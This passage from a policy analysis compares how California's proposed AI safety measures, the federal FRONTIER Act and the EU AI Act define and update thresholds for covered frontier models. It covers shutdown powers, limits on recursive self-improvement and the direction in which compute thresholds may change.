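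California is considering much heavier duties. The state's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 16 November, after an executive order described in CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The document recommends mandatory standards, independent testing and a power to order the emergency shutdown of dangerous models. No new definition of a frontier model appears in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) or in the list of recommendations in Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

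Accounts of the proposals differ on which companies the new standards would cover. The governor's announcement refers to "all AI companies", while UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a news agency's report, refers to major developers of advanced models. The proposals are not binding, so legislators would have to decide in a bill which companies to cover. That choice would matter more than it did for SB 53, because a shutdown order would burden a company far more than having to publish a report.

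Another proposal would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's announcement describes as an AI model designing its own successor "without human input". As a strict legal definition, that would be easy to evade, because a company could ask an engineer to approve each step without reading it. A cluster definition might consider how much of the research AI did, how closely people reviewed it and how much computing the research used. Jefferson Public Radio reports a separate recommendation that developers disclose the computing they use to automate AI development, which would supply the last of these figures.

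### A federal threshold that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act would give an official more power than SB 53 does, but only to raise thresholds. The bill as introduced in July 2026 allows a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to "increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, and requires a review at least every two years of whether an increase is warranted. If the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^27, repealing that regulation might restore 10^26, but going any lower would take an act of Congress.

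This limit conflicts with the bill's test for choosing a threshold. The Under Secretary must choose the threshold best suited to covering the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk and leaving out those that don't, accounting for efficiency gains. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with 10^25 operations, that test would require a lower threshold, which the Under Secretary would have no power to set. SB 53 has nearly the reverse problem. Its aim of covering the frontier suggests a rising threshold, yet the Department of Technology may recommend a change in either direction.

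The sponsors may have wanted to assure small developers that no official could extend the law to them. Congress could give the same assurance by setting a minimum for the threshold or separately exempting small companies, and still let the Under Secretary respond to more efficient training. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the Under Secretary should at least be able to raise or lower the threshold. He would prefer that the definition also include any foundation model that scores high enough on any one of several tests, which the Department of Commerce would choose and update.

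King's proposal would turn the bill's strict definition into a small cluster:

compute above the threshold, or a high score on test 1, or a high score on test 2, and so on

It would cover the distilled model in the opening table if that model did well on a hacking test. The narrow biological model would still not be covered, because it is not a foundation model. The outdated model would remain covered, because adding a criterion with "or" cannot remove anything from the category.

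Any increase would be fairly slow. The Under Secretary would have to publish a proposal, consider public comments, and then wait at least 180 days before the final regulation took effect. The regulation would apply only to duties arising after that date, which protects fair notice. The same steps would slow a decrease if Congress allowed one. Suppose a review happened every two years and the change took effect six months later. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about sixteenfold over those two and a half years.

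The Under Secretary might also lack the staff to do the work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an article on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill has no section establishing the office, authorises no money for it and gives it no hiring authority. The Center for Data Innovation instead wants Congress to direct the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and a process for updating it.

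The EU has the most flexible arrangement of the laws compared here, at least on paper:

| Law or bill | Who can change the compute threshold | Direction | Required review |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The legislature | Either | Recommendations every year |
| FRONTIER Act | The Under Secretary, within limits | Up only | At least every two years |
| EU AI Act | The Commission | Either | Amendment when necessary |

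The Commission changes the EU threshold through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that the European Parliament or the Council of member governments can block within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission can also designate individual models, so it can deal with a dangerous model below the threshold without changing the threshold first.
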